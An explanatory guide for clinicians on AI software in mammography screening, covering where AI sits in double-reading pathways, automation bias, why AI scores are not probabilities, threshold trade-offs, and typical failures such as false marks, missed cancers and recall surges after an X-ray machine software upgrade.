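# Training clinicians to use diagnostic AI and handling AI failures in screening programmes

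## How screening works and where AI enters the reading

Breast cancer screening uses regular X-rays of women who have no symptoms to find cancers while they are still small. An organised programme invites every woman in an age band. Norway's programme, for example, invites women aged 50 to 69 every two years. The X-ray is called a mammogram, and the person who interprets it is called the reader. Readers are radiologists or, in England and some other places, specially trained radiographers.

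In recent years, programmes in Sweden, Germany and elsewhere have added AI software that analyses the same images as the human reader and marks suspicious areas, gives a score, or does both. Breast radiologists are scarce, and even two of them reading the same images miss some cancers. The software also misses cancers and flags some healthy women. People who work with it need to know which of its errors they can catch, which depends on where the programme uses it in the screening pathway.

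### From the X-ray to the letter

In Germany a radiographer takes four images, a view from above and an oblique view of each breast. Two radiologists then read them independently. This is called double reading and is usual in European programmes. If either radiologist finds the examination suspicious, at least the two readers and a head radiologist discuss it to reach a consensus. If they still find it suspicious, the programme recalls the woman for further tests such as ultrasound, extra X-ray views or magnetic resonance imaging. Some recalled women then have a biopsy, in which a doctor takes a tissue sample. Everyone else gets a negative result. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) describe this pathway as the setting for their study of AI at 12 German sites, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*. Some of the team work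 for Vara, which makes the AI system.

Norwegian readers score each breast from 1 (negative) to 5 (high suspicion of malignancy), and a score of 2 or higher from either reader sends the examination to consensus. In 2024, 7.2% of examinations went to consensus, and the programme recalled 3.2% of the women screened and found cancer in 0.63% of all women screened (Hovda, Holen and Hofvind, 2026, *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI*).

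In England, the NHS Breast Screening Programme (2024) requires double reading and expects women to receive their results within two weeks. Services can choose whether the second reader sees the first reader's opinion. A small group or an experienced third reader makes the final decision in a step called arbitration. Some services send only disagreements to arbitration, while others, especially those with high recall rates, also send examinations that both readers found abnormal.

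According to the English guidance for readers, the arbitrator cannot increase the sensitivity of the reading, only reduce unnecessary recalls. This is because arbitration receives only flagged examinations. If both readers call an examination normal, usually nobody looks at it again until the next round or until the woman finds a lump.

In the United States, one radiologist usually reads each screening exam alone, often with computer-aided detection software, and decides whether the patient is recalled or gets a negative letter.

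### Counting right and wrong results

Suppose a programme with double reading screens 10,000 women, 60 of whom have breast cancer. The readers send 700 examinations to consensus. The programme recalls 300 women, 75 of them have a biopsy, and 45 turn out to have cancer. The other 9,700 women get a negative result, and 15 of those women have cancer. The usual measures of accuracy come from these counts.

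| Measure | What it is | Among the 10,000 women |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | Share of women with cancer whose cancer screening finds | 45 of 60, or 75% |
| Specificity | Share of women without cancer who get a negative result | 9,685 of 9,940, or 97.4% |
| Recall rate | Share of all screened women whom the programme calls back | 300 of 10,000, or 3% |
| Positive predictive value of recall | Share of recalled women who have cancer | 45 of 300, or 15% |
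| Interval cancers | Cancers that doctors diagnose after a negative screen and before the next scheduled one | 15, or 1.5 per 1,000 women |

The group is imaginary, but its numbers are close to measured ones. The consensus and recall rates are roughly Norway's. In the German study, about a quarter of recalled women had a biopsy, and about 60% of those biopsies showed cancer. Sensitivity and the interval cancer rate are close to those in the ordinary-reading arm of MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to AI-supported or ordinary double reading. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a sensitivity of 73.8% and 1.76 interval cancers per 1,000 women in that arm. Specificity there was 98.5%, slightly higher than the imaginary programme's.

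Programmes can't know the total of 60 on the day of screening. They add the cancers found at screening to the interval cancers that surface later, so the count is complete only when the next round is due. Some of the 15 interval cancers may not have been visible on the screening images. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025), radiologists re-examined the screening images of 119 Swiss interval cancers and found visible signs in 37. At that rate, about five of the 15 women had a cancer that a reader could have seen. The other ten or so still lower the measured sensitivity of screening, even though they were not reading errors.

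Screening uses a second reader because one person may see a cancer that another misses. *Single Reader Hit and Miss Rates in the Breast Screening Service*, the Royal College of Radiologists' audit template for British units, puts such cancers at about 10% of those found, which would be four or five of the 45. The European Commission's *European guidelines on breast cancer screening and diagnosis* (2019) pooled three studies and found a sensitivity of 83% for double reading against 75% for single reading, or about five more cancers detected for every 60 present. Leaving out one study or another lowers both figures but keeps a gap of five to seven percentage points. All three studies used film, which most European programmes have since replaced with digital images. The evidence on false alarms conflicts. The same three studies found 10 fewer per 1,000 women with double reading, while four cohort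 studies in the same assessment found about four more.

### Where the AI can sit

An AI system can be wrong about an examination in two ways. A false-negative output leaves a cancer unmarked or marks the wrong place. A false-positive output flags an examination that contains no cancer. False positives are easier to catch, because someone reviews the flagged examination before the woman has a biopsy. The four roles below differ mainly in who can still catch a false negative.

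An AI system can outline suspicious regions on the images during an ordinary read. If it leaves a cancer unmarked, each reader can still find it, since each still looks at the whole examination. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, a systematic review of ways to integrate AI, describes an arrangement in which both radiologists see the marks during their routine reads. If a missing mark makes one of them search less, it can do the same to the other, and the two reads lose some of the independence that justified having two readers. With single reading, the radiologist is the only check on an AI false negative. Korea's national programme uses single reading, and *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, another review, includes a Korean study of AI support for the lone reader.

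**Triage to one or two readers.** The AI score determines how many radiologists read each examination. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* (Conti, Capetti and colleagues, 2026) explains that in MASAI, the AI system gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10. AI marks were also available. A score that is too high adds an extra read, while one that is too low for an examination containing a cancer leaves a single radiologist to find it.

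In a more radical form of triage, no one would read the low-scoring examinations. In the German study, radiologists found 20 cancers in AI-supported examinations that the software had tagged as normal. Those cancers would have been missed at screening if no one had read the examinations. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) discusses a retrospective Norwegian study in which triage could have cut human reading by about 70% while missing 2.7% of the cancers found at screening. At that rate, triage would miss about one of the 45.

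Official advice on removing readers is unsettled. In the July 2026 printing of the European Commission's *European guidelines on breast cancer screening and diagnosis*, the expert group suggests using AI to support double reading and suggests against replacing double reading with AI-supported single reading. Both suggestions rest on evidence of very low certainty. MASAI's triage falls between these two approaches. The trial's leader says in Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* that many Swedish regions have nonetheless begun to introduce AI-supported screening. The Italian newspaper Il Sole 24 Ore's *Oncological prevention* reports a new national recommendation that not every screening mammogram needs two radiologists.

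When AI replaces one of the two readers, the programme compares its result with the remaining reader's. *Assessing artificial intelligence in breast screening with stratified results*, a retrospective study of 306,839 mammograms, examines designs in which a second human reads the case whenever the AI and the first reader disagree. A cancer that the AI misses but the first reader flags therefore goes to the second human, but if both miss it, the case is closed. The replaced reader would have found some of the four or five cancers that only one of two human readers sees, so the AI has to find them instead.

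When AI replaces one reader, the human reader's judgement benefits because they can record an opinion before seeing any AI output. The time saving is modest. Hovda and colleagues estimated that replacing one reader across Norway would free about 3.3 full-time positions, or 4.5% of the radiologists' total work at the breast centres, and that a rise in the recall rate from 3.2% to 5.5% would add more work than this saves.

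**A warning after a normal call.** The reader first interprets the examination without AI marks. If the reader calls it normal but the AI system has classed it as highly suspicious, an alert outlines the suspected area, and the reader accepts or rejects it. Vara calls this a safety net. If the software misses a cancer, no alert appears, and the reader's call stands unless the other reader objects. If the reader rejects a correct alert, only the other reader can still catch the cancer. Some programmes have tested a version in which one reader cannot dismiss a flag alone. In the Swedish ScreenTrustCAD study, summarised in *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, the AI system acted as a third reader alongside two radiologists who did not see its results. An examination above a set score went to a consensus discussion even if neither radiologist had picked it out. The group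 could still dismiss a correct flag.

The German product combines this alert with a "normal" tag that readers see in their worklist before they open the examination. A programme that buys one AI system may therefore be using it in several roles, each with its own gap.

### Automation bias and under-reliance

The European Society of Breast Imaging's recommendations (Schiaffino, Bernardi and colleagues, 2025, in *ESR Essentials*) treat AI as an optional aid. Radiologists can overrule its findings without explaining why in the report, though they might not use that freedom well.

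Automation bias is the tendency to favour an automated suggestion over one's own contrary evidence, or to search less because the system shows nothing. *Ethics of artificial intelligence in radiology*, a joint statement by European and North American societies, divides the resulting mistakes into omission and commission errors. In an omission error, the reader misses what the system missed. In an example from Conti and colleagues, the software marks nothing on a mammogram during a busy session, and the radiologist quickly signs it off as negative, missing a small mass with spiky edges. In a commission error, the reader accepts a wrong output despite evidence against it, for instance by sending a harmless shadow to consensus because the software outlined it. The two can be hard to tell apart when a radiologist notices a cancer but dismisses it because the system gave it a low score.

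Under-reliance is the opposite fault, in which a reader dismisses correct AI output. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a statement by five radiology societies, discusses it as "algorithmic aversion" alongside automation bias. The same reader can show both faults, and warning people against one can push them towards the other.

These faults are hard for readers to notice because few of the women screened have cancer. A reader who called all 10,000 women in the imaginary group healthy would be right 99.4% of the time. The NHS Breast Screening Programme asks its readers to read at least 4,000 screening examinations a year, and at the same cancer rate about 24 of those would be from women with cancer. If the AI system missed one in five of these cancers, the reader would encounter about five misses a year and would nearly always be right to trust the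 absence of a mark.

When a reader searches too little and misses a cancer, the reader gets no sign of the error at the time. The woman gets a negative letter, and in a two-year programme her cancer may take most of two years to appear. English services review interval cancers and use them to teach readers, but this feedback comes long after the reading session. It is also hard to interpret, because many interval cancers were not visible on the screening images.

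Feedback on commission errors comes sooner, since the assessment clinic soon finds that the woman is healthy. But 255 of the 300 recalled women are healthy, so one more unnecessary recall looks like ordinary caution. Under-reliance is hard to notice for a similar reason. Even among the alerts that German radiologists accepted, fewer than one in five led to a cancer diagnosis, so a reader who habitually rejects alerts will usually be right.

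Fast reading makes these problems worse. In Norway, the median reading takes 25 seconds. Eisemann and colleagues measured a median of 16 seconds for examinations the software tagged "normal" and 30 seconds for those it left unclassified. The tag may not have caused the difference, because examinations tagged "normal" are probably easier to read and the study could not time readers working without AI. But *Ethics of artificial intelligence in radiology* identifies rapid reading as a condition that makes omission errors more likely, and when a reader spends 16 seconds on four images, a proper search may take only a few seconds longer than a cursory one.

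## What a reader needs to know about how the model works

An AI system's score often looks like a percentage or a grade out of ten. A reader who treats it as either will misjudge it, even when the software is working as intended.

### From pixels to a score

A digital mammogram is a grid of brightness values. An image from one Siemens machine has 2,800 by 3,518 of them, or nearly ten million. Older computer-aided detection software searched the grid for features that engineers had defined, such as a lesion's shape, size or texture. Current systems use deep learning, which derives the features from examples, as *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology* explains.

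Developers train a diagnostic AI on examinations whose outcome they already know. Its neural network turns the pixels of each examination into a number, and the training program compares that number with the right answer. The program then adjusts the network's internal settings slightly to reduce the error. After many thousands of examinations, the network gives high numbers for most cancers and low numbers for most normal tissue. Nobody chooses the patterns it uses to do this, and they are hard to list afterwards.

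The correct answers used to train the model come from biopsies and follow-up. *Multi-vendor robustness analysis of a commercial artificial intelligence system for breast cancer* (Riveira-Martin, Rodríguez-Ruiz and colleagues, 2023) describes the training set for version 1.6.0 of Transpara, a Dutch system. The MASAI trial later tested a newer version. The training set held 8,800 examinations with biopsy-proven cancer, 5,000 with benign findings and 183,000 without cancer. To label an examination as cancer-free, the developers relied on one year of follow-up after clinical examinations and two years after screening. If a slow-growing cancer surfaced after that period, the earlier examination would have been labelled normal.

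About 4.5% of those training examinations contained cancer, roughly seven times the rate in screening. The Korean maker Lunit (2026) reports a share above 30% in its own training data. Developers need many cancers to train the network, but its raw output then reflects a population in which cancer is common.

One Transpara module searches an examination for calcifications (small specks of calcium), and another searches for soft-tissue lesions. The software combines their findings into suspicious regions, scores each region from 1 to 100, and then uses the region scores to give the whole examination a score from 1 to 10. In version 1.7.3, which German radiologists tested in *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, a region score of 60 or more gives the examination a 10.

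Other products use a simpler method. Lunit's mammography software gives each breast the score of its most suspicious lesion, according to Innolitics' *Lunit INSIGHT MMG*, a summary of the product's US regulatory record. MammoScreen scores each breast the same way, then gives the examination the higher of the two scores, according to the company's guide to its score (MammoScreen, 2025).

A single region can therefore determine the score of an entire examination, and the examination score doesn't show which region. In the German study, one woman's examination scored 10 because of a finding in her right breast, but her cancer was in the left. The researchers rightly counted this as a miss. A single lesion can also have two scores, because the software scores each view. In *AI-aided detection of malignant lesions in mammography screening*, a study of 120 examinations with cancer, the average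 lesion score was 74 in the view from above and 66 in the oblique view.

The last stage is the threshold, which turns the model's ranking into an action, such as the software drawing a mark or the programme sending the examination to a second reader. One product can have several thresholds. MammoScreen, for instance, detects lesions and scores them out of 10, but displays only those that score 5 or more.

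### What the model leaves out

Radiologists routinely compare a mammogram with the woman's earlier ones, because a density that has looked the same for six years is less worrying than a new one. Transpara 1.7.0 cannot do this because it analyses only the current images, without information about age or risk factors, according to the Australian evaluation *Performance of artificial intelligence in 7533 consecutive prevalent screening mammograms*. According to AuntMinnie's *FDA clears latest version of Transpara breast AI software*, version 2.1 can compare the examination with up to three earlier ones over six years and adjusts the region scores based on the comparison.

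A reader using the older version of the software has to compare the current images with earlier ones without its help, and should expect some high scores on harmless tissue that has not changed for years. The newer version's score already includes part of that comparison, but only if the software received the earlier images. A woman at her first screen has none, and those of a woman who has moved from another region may not have been transferred.

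Software that analyses only images cannot take account of a lump the woman mentioned to the radiographer, her family history or the operation that left a scar. A low score is therefore no reason to discount a symptom she reported.

### The same number on two products

Transpara and MammoScreen both score examinations from 1 to 10, but their scales work differently. Transpara's maker sets the scale so that about a tenth of normal examinations receive each score. Since nearly all screening examinations are normal, about one in ten receives a 10, whatever the population's cancer rate. MammoScreen groups scores into low suspicion (1 to 4), indeterminate (5 and 6) and high suspicion (7 to 10), and the number of examinations in each group differs greatly.

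In *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran two versions of Transpara on 117,709 Norwegian screening examinations. The table compares their results for version 2.1 with the figures MammoScreen reports for 99,190 examinations. The Norwegian results include interval cancers, but MammoScreen's may not, so the rates are only roughly comparable.

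| Product and score | Share of examinations | Examinations with cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Transpara 2.1, score 1–7 | 68% | 1 in 1,045 |
| Transpara 2.1, score 8–9 | 21% | 1 in 300 |
| Transpara 2.1, score 10 | 11% | 1 in 16 |
| MammoScreen, score 1–4 | 77% | 1 in 1,520 |
| MammoScreen, score 5–6 | 20% | 1 in 100 |
| MammoScreen, score 7–10 | 3% | 1 in 9 |

A score of 7 is in the low-risk group on one product and in the red, high-suspicion group on the other. A radiologist who works at two sites with different software could easily read one product's scores as if they came from the other.

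Even within one product, a high score can mean a below-average risk of cancer. Only 55 of the 11,546 Norwegian examinations with a Transpara score of 9 out of 10 contained cancer. That is 0.48%, compared with an average of 0.80% for all the examinations in the study. Cancers are so concentrated at score 10 that every lower score carries a below-average risk.

### Why a score of 87 is not an 87% chance of cancer

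In *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, Pesapane, a breast radiologist in Milan, says every trainee should learn the difference between a score and a probability, and uses an output of 87 as his example. The difference involves two properties of a model, and a model can have one without the other.

Discrimination is a model's ability to rank examinations with cancer above those without it. It is usually measured by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen examination with cancer scores higher than a randomly chosen one without. Random scores would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1. Larsen and colleagues measured an AUC of 0.928 for Transpara 2.1, counting both screen-detected and interval cancers.

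A model's scores are calibrated if, read as probabilities, they match how often cancer is actually present. Of every 100 regions given a score of 87 by a calibrated model, 87 would turn out to be cancer. The AUC doesn't measure calibration, because it depends only on the order of the scores. Halving every score would turn an 87 into 43.5 but leave the AUC unchanged.

The word "calibrated" is confusing because product descriptions also use it in another sense. *Can we reduce the workload of mammographic screening*, a study of an early Transpara version, calls the 1-to-10 score "calibrated" because each value covers a tenth of normal examinations. The developers calibrated the score using only mammograms without abnormalities, so this cannot have tied the scores to how often cancer occurs.

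The German study shows that region scores are far from being percentage probabilities of cancer. An examination was flagged if it had a region score of 60 or more. If those scores were probabilities, at least 60% of the 1,223 flagged examinations, or more than 730, would have contained cancer. The radiologists found 102, which is 8.3%. Some of the others may contain undetected cancers, but far fewer than 600 of them.

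A score of 87 probably means a higher risk than the average for that group, since the software ranks it near the top. Finding out how much higher requires counting outcomes at that score in a population like the reader's own. MammoScreen's "1 in 9" comes from such a count, but it covers a whole band of scores.

The score does not measure how dangerous a cancer is. Lunit tells users that its scores indicate the AI's confidence, not severity. In the German study, Transpara gave a score of 2 to an examination that contained a triple-negative cancer, a type that tends to be aggressive.

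### What a flag is worth

The chance that a flagged woman has cancer also depends on how common cancer is among the women screened. Suppose an AI system flags 51 of the 60 women with breast cancer (85%) among the 10,000 imaginary women from the previous section, and about 795 of the 9,940 without it (8%). These numbers do not describe any particular product.

The system has flagged 846 women, and 51 of them have cancer, or about 6%. In general:

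share of flags with cancer = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ (sensitivity × prevalence + false-alarm rate × (1 − prevalence))

In this example, 0.6% of women have cancer (the prevalence), and 8% of women without cancer get a positive result (the false-alarm rate). The probability that a woman with a positive result has cancer is 0.0051 ÷ (0.0051 + 0.0795), or about 0.06.

On a test set of 100 examinations with cancer and 100 without, the same system flags 85 of the first group and 8 of the second, so about 91% of its flags are cancers. This percentage is higher than before because the test set includes far fewer healthy women who could be falsely flagged, not because the software is any better.

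The chance of cancer in an unflagged examination also depends on how common cancer is in the group being examined. In screening, 9 of the 9,154 unflagged women have cancer, about one in 1,000, compared with 15 of 107, or 14%, in the test set. A reader who learns to use a product on a teaching set with many cancers will overestimate the chance of cancer in real screening, whether or not the product flags the examination.

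Norwegian data show a similar gap. The sample in *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway* was enriched with cancers, with 1,254 among 13,896 examinations. About 80% of the cancers scored 10, and about 46% of the examinations with that score contained cancer. In Larsen and colleagues' ordinary screening sample, Transpara 1.7 gave a 10 to a similar share of the cancers, 78%, but only 6% of the examinations that scored 10 contained cancer.

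### Moving the threshold

The programme in the example could move the threshold to reduce either its 795 false alarms or its nine unflagged cancers, but this would not change the model's ranking. The "lower" and "higher" rows below are again illustrative.

| Threshold | Cancers flagged, of 60 | Others flagged, of 9,940 | Share of flags with cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | 54 | 1,590 | 3.3% |
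| Original | 51 | 795 | 6.0% |
| Higher | 45 | 298 | 13% |

Lowering the threshold flags three more cancers but causes 795 more false alarms, or 265 for each extra cancer. Raising it removes 497 false alarms but leaves six more cancers unflagged. The flags in the last row look much more trustworthy, but that is a poor reason to choose that threshold. A programme has to decide how serious an unflagged cancer is, which depends on whether two people, one person or nobody will read the examination afterwards.

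Real products show the same trade-off. When the US regulator, the FDA, cleared Transpara 2.1, it published the maker's test results at three settings (FDA, 2024). On 2D mammograms, the system found 97.4% of cancers at a specificity of 70%, 95.2% at 80% and 80.8% at 97%. Among the 10,000 women, the most sensitive setting would flag 58 with cancer and 2,982 without, and the strictest would flag 48 with cancer and 298 without. The system would probably find fewer cancers in real screening, because the lesions in the test set were larger. Their median diameter was about 16 mm, compared with 12 mm for the invasive cancers that screening found in Larsen and colleagues' sample.

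In the Norwegian results, flagging examinations that scored 9 on the 1-to-10 scale, as well as those that scored 10, would nearly double the number of flags, from 12,605 to 24,151. The extra 11,546 examinations would include 28 cancers that the radiologists had found anyway and 27 that surfaced later as interval cancers. A programme that keeps both its readers could therefore catch at most 27 more cancers.

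A threshold chosen using a study's own test results may miss cancers in later examinations. *A Multi-Modal AI System for Screening Mammography* (2025) describes a research model that scores examinations from 0 to 1. Its developers report that radiologists could have skipped the lowest-scoring 43.8% of examinations without missing a cancer. But they had set this threshold at the lowest score that any cancer in the test set received, so it could not have missed one there. A cancer in the next set of examinations may score lower. The developers say that nobody has validated the approach in clinical use.

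### What a box or heatmap shows

Transpara outlines suspicious soft tissue and marks calcifications with a diamond. Lunit's software can shade suspicious areas in colour or grey. In both products, the mark shows where the model's output passed the display threshold.

The coloured patch on a heat map doesn't show why the model marked that area. Two radiologists can discuss whether a mass has spiky edges or the tissue is pulling inwards, but the patch gives a reader no such reason to check. Pesapane therefore treats the map as a prompt to look again, and warns that it can make a wrong assessment feel more convincing.

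Some products add a label such as "mass" or "calcification", but this helps only a little. In the German study, Transpara gave a region score of 64 to a finding in a 69-year-old woman and classed it as a mass. Neither of the two readers had flagged her examination. The consensus group decided that the finding was an architectural distortion, in which the normal pattern of the tissue is disturbed, and it proved to be an invasive cancer. Transpara had marked the right location, but its label was arguably wrong, and a reader who looked there for a mass and found none might have dismissed the mark.

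The software can also rank an examination correctly but mark the wrong place, as happened in some of the examinations used to test a new version of Lunit's software. The FDA (2026) clearance reports an AUC of 0.910 on 2,412 US mammograms. The AUC fell to 0.817 when a cancer counted only if the software's map also overlapped the lesion, and was 0.873 under a looser rule based on the map's highest point.

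An unmarked area is even harder to interpret. The model may have detected nothing there, or it may have detected a lesion and scored it just below the threshold. Lunit's software is designed to leave visible lesions unmarked if it does not rate them as suspicious. By MammoScreen's own figures, 8.6% of cancers were in examinations that scored 4 or less, where the reader would have seen no marks.

### Questions about the installed product

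US rules require makers of this kind of software to describe its intended users and patients, its inputs and outputs, the compatible equipment and the test results. Innolitics, which republishes FDA records, reproduces the text. Readers elsewhere can ask for the same information. They should be able to answer these questions about the system on their own workstation:

1. What is it for, and when should the reader open its output? The US clearance for Lunit's software tells physicians to view it after they have finished their first read. Transpara's allows use before, during or after. Both describe an aid for a physician who still reviews the whole examination, which is a narrower role than triage in a Swedish programme.

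2. Which version is running, and at what threshold? Of the 737 screen-detected cancers in Larsen and colleagues' study, 58 rose to a score of 10 when the researchers switched from version 1.7 to 2.1, and 11 dropped below it. One 4 mm cancer went from 5 to 10.

3. What goes into the score? The reader should know whether the software uses earlier examinations, and whether it received them for this particular woman. It also matters whether the product accepts tomosynthesis, a form of mammography that produces a stack of thin slices. The Lunit version above takes only 2D images.

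4. Whose images did the developers train it on, and how did they establish that the normal ones were normal? Makers keep much of this private, and the published counts need care. NICE's *Artificial intelligence in mammography*, a briefing from the English health guidance body, gives Transpara 1.6.0 over a million training and validation images, while Riveira-Martin and colleagues list about 197,000 examinations for the same version. With four images per examination, those two figures are not far apart. NICE also notes that the images included some from the English screening programme. An English service should therefore make sure that any test on its own archive uses images the developers never had.

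5. Did the maker test it on this model of X-ray machine? Only 241 of the 2,412 mammograms in Lunit's US test came from Siemens equipment, which is what both Norwegian centres in Larsen and colleagues' study used. A good overall AUC does not settle the matter, because a threshold can behave differently on another manufacturer's images even when the ranking holds up.

6. What did the validation measure? A test of the software alone cannot show how well people read with it. The reader should also ask how many of the test examinations contained cancer, who ran the test and how long they followed the women with normal results. For most of the normal examinations in Transpara's US test, follow-up lasted at least a year. In a programme that screens every two years, many interval cancers appear after that.

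7. When does the maker expect it to perform badly? The US rules require a list of known limitations, such as poor image quality or particular groups of patients. If a manufacturer will not answer questions about its data, Pesapane suggests treating the silence as information too.

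## How the AI fails and which failures a reader can see

The reader is best placed to catch AI failures that show in a single examination, but some failures show only when someone adds up the results of hundreds or thousands of examinations. A radiologist who sees an outline around an old scar can tell at once that the software is wrong. The same radiologist may not notice if the software starts flagging three times as many women as it did last month, because each flag looks like any other.

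| Failure | Usual cause | Sign | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mark on harmless tissue | Scars, clips and benign calcifications resemble cancer | The marked finding has not changed for years | A reader with the earlier images and the woman's history |
| Visible cancer left unmarked | Dense tissue hides the lesion, or it is faint or in an unusual place | Only the lesion itself | A reader who searches the whole image |
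| High score, wrong place | A harmless finding raised the score | The mark and the cancer do not coincide | A reader who keeps looking beyond the mark |
| No output | Incompatible machine, missing view or technical fault | An empty result | The reader, if the display separates "not analysed" from "nothing found" |
| Too many flags | New equipment or software shifts the scores up | A jump in the share of women flagged | Whoever counts flags for each machine |
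| Too few flags | The equipment produces images that get low scores | A low share flagged, and later more missed cancers | Whoever counts flags for each machine |
| One group of women served worse | The training or test data held few such women | More false alarms or misses in that group | Staff who can compare results between groups |

### Marks on harmless tissue

Current systems often flag harmless calcifications. In *High risk score of breast cancer by artificial intelligence (AI)*, Martiniussen, Bergan and colleagues (2026) ran Lunit's product and a Norwegian research model on about 130,000 screening examinations. They reviewed 120 examinations that scored in the top 5% on both models although the women had no cancer in the next six years, and compared them with 120 equally high-scoring examinations in which screening had found cancer.

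The AI marked only calcifications in about 70% of the cancer-free examinations, compared with 25% of the cancers. Most of the harmless calcifications were amorphous, meaning too small or hazy to have a clear shape. A mass with spiky edges was the most common feature among the cancers (29%) and never appeared among the false flags. However, both original readers had called all the cancer-free examinations normal, so the sample excludes any false flag that would also have worried a radiologist.

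Earlier images help a reader dismiss such marks. The reviewers had earlier images for 60 of the 120 cancer-free examinations and scored 56 of those 60 as negative. They scored 35 of the other 60 as negative. Knowing that none of the women had cancer probably raised both figures, but it doesn't explain the gap. A false mark is therefore likely to be hardest to dismiss at a woman's first screen, when there are no earlier images.

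AI software and radiologists tend to raise false alarms about different things. *What a DBT Screening Study Reveals About False Positives with AI* (Hall, 2025) describes a study of 3,183 tomosynthesis examinations at the University of California, Los Angeles. The AI software, Transpara, had the same false-positive rate as the radiologists, 10%, but only 13% of the false-positive examinations were flagged by both. The AI's false alarms contained 932 separate findings, compared with 315 for the radiologists. Benign calcifications made up 40% of the AI's findings, while masses were the radiologists' most common error.

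The software also marks signs of previous treatment. *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool* (Ambinder, Paulbeck and colleagues, 2026) shows that at Johns Hopkins, an American hospital group, Transpara marked an unchanged surgical scar and the small clips that doctors leave at a biopsy site. The reader can recognise these, but the software places at most two marks on each view. The researchers suggest that scars and clips may use up both marks and leave none for a cancer elsewhere in the breast.

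### Cancers the software leaves unmarked

Lunit's software failed to mark the right place in 154 of 1,097 invasive cancers (14%) in a Korean study summarised in Breast360's *Study Identifies Factors that Lead to AI-missed Breast Cancers*. Two American studies found similar rates. Ambinder and colleagues report that Transpara did not mark 14.6% of cancers. The ASCO Post's *AI Enhances Detection of Missed Breast Cancers on Screening Tomosynthesis* reports that the AI did not mark 15.6% of the cancers that radiologists had found.

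Three radiologists, who did not know which cancers the software had missed, judged 95 of the 154 Korean misses visible enough to act on. According to Yee, in *Particular breast cancer features contribute to AI-mammography misses*, dense tissue explained 56 of these. Another 22 lay outside the main glandular area, most often behind the nipple or in the fat behind the gland. Architectural distortion accounted for 12 and amorphous calcifications for five. The software often marks amorphous calcifications falsely, but it also misses some that are cancer, so a reader can't simply ignore them.

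One of the missed cancers was an 11 mm mass with spiky edges in a 42-year-old woman. The software gave it a low score and no mark, yet all three radiologists called it suspicious, so a reader who searched the image normally had a good chance of catching the error. But radiologists had also missed about a third of the cancers the AI missed, according to RSNA's *How Well Does AI Detect Invasive Breast Cancers?*.

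The missed cancers tended to be small and of lower grade. The software missed 17.2% of hormone-sensitive cancers but only 9% of the HER2-enriched type, which often comes with calcifications. *An Exploration of Discrepant Recalls Between AI and Human Readers* (van Winkel, Sechopoulos and colleagues, 2025) also found that the cancers the AI missed were smaller than those human readers missed, with medians of 9 mm and 21 mm. The study had only 26 cases, from enriched test sets, so the exact sizes are unreliable.

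Some misses don't show in the published accuracy figures. At Johns Hopkins, 188 of 205 examinations with cancer had an intermediate or elevated score, but the software marked the cancer itself in only 175. In the other 13, the score counted as a success although the software had marked a different spot. A reader who checks the mark, finds a harmless scar and stops looking could miss the cancer.

### Examinations without a result

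Sometimes the software produces no output. About 10% of the Johns Hopkins examinations had no AI output available. *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* (Blum, Morant and colleagues, 2026), a study of a Swiss programme, had to exclude 4,256 examinations from a site whose X-ray machine was incompatible with the software. The software could not process another 485 because of incomplete images or other technical problems.

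A reader can easily see that a result is missing if the display indicates it. If the display only shows images without marks, the reader could mistake an unanalysed examination for one the software classified as normal. When AI replaces a reader, someone also has to send the unanalysed examinations to a second human reader.

### Too many flags

Even in ordinary use, an AI system can flag many more examinations than a programme could act on. Another UCLA study, published in the *American Journal of Roentgenology* in 2025, compared Transpara 1.7.1 with radiologists on more than 30,000 examinations. Among the 26,693 two-dimensional mammograms, there were 3,625 false positives in the elevated-risk category and 7,365 in the intermediate category (Hall, 2025, *Large Mammography Study Shows Mixed Results with AI in Breast Cancer Screening*).

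Recalling every woman with an elevated score would have produced a recall rate of 14.0%, and also recalling those with intermediate scores would have raised it to 41.8%. The radiologists recalled 7.2%. The study was retrospective and came from one centre. It tested the AI alone, so it doesn't show how many women radiologists would have recalled after seeing these scores. It does show that an intermediate score is a poor reason for recall, because the published percentages imply that at most about 1% of those examinations contained cancer.

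A change in the images can make the AI flag many more examinations. In 2023, Clarisse de Vries and colleagues published a retrospective study of Mia, a British AI system, using screening data from NHS Grampian in Scotland. Mia scores each examination from 0 to 1, and its maker, Kheiron, had set the threshold for recall at 0.1117. Kheiron ran the software on the mammograms of 55,916 women who had attended between April 2016 and March 2019, without access to their outcomes. University researchers then compared the scores with the outcomes. The women had already received their screening results, so the scores did not affect their care.

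At the preset threshold, Mia would have recalled 21,929 of the 45,444 women in the test portion of the data (48.3%). The screening service had recalled 5.0% of all the women in the study. The software still ranked examinations well, with an AUC of 0.95, but the threshold was too low for these images, and nearly half of the healthy women scored above it.

All five X-ray machines were Hologic Selenia Dimensions, and nobody had evaluated Mia on that type of machine. Kheiron had calibrated Mia on other machines, including an older Hologic one. Researchers call this distribution shift, a difference between the images or people an AI was built on and those it is used on.

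The team gave Kheiron 16,204 examinations to set a new threshold for the site. With that threshold, 0.2938, Mia's monthly recall rate jumped on four of the five machines, on a different date for each. Image metadata showed that each jump coincided with an upgrade of the X-ray machine's software from version 1.7 to 1.8, while Mia itself had not changed. The monthly recall rate roughly tripled, from between 8.3% and 13.2% before the upgrade to between 23.8% and 38.6% after it.

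The upgrade did not noticeably worsen the human readers' performance. The first reader's sensitivity was 85.4% before it and 87.9% after it, and specificity barely changed. A radiologist looking at the new images would have had little reason to suspect that the software was now scoring them differently.

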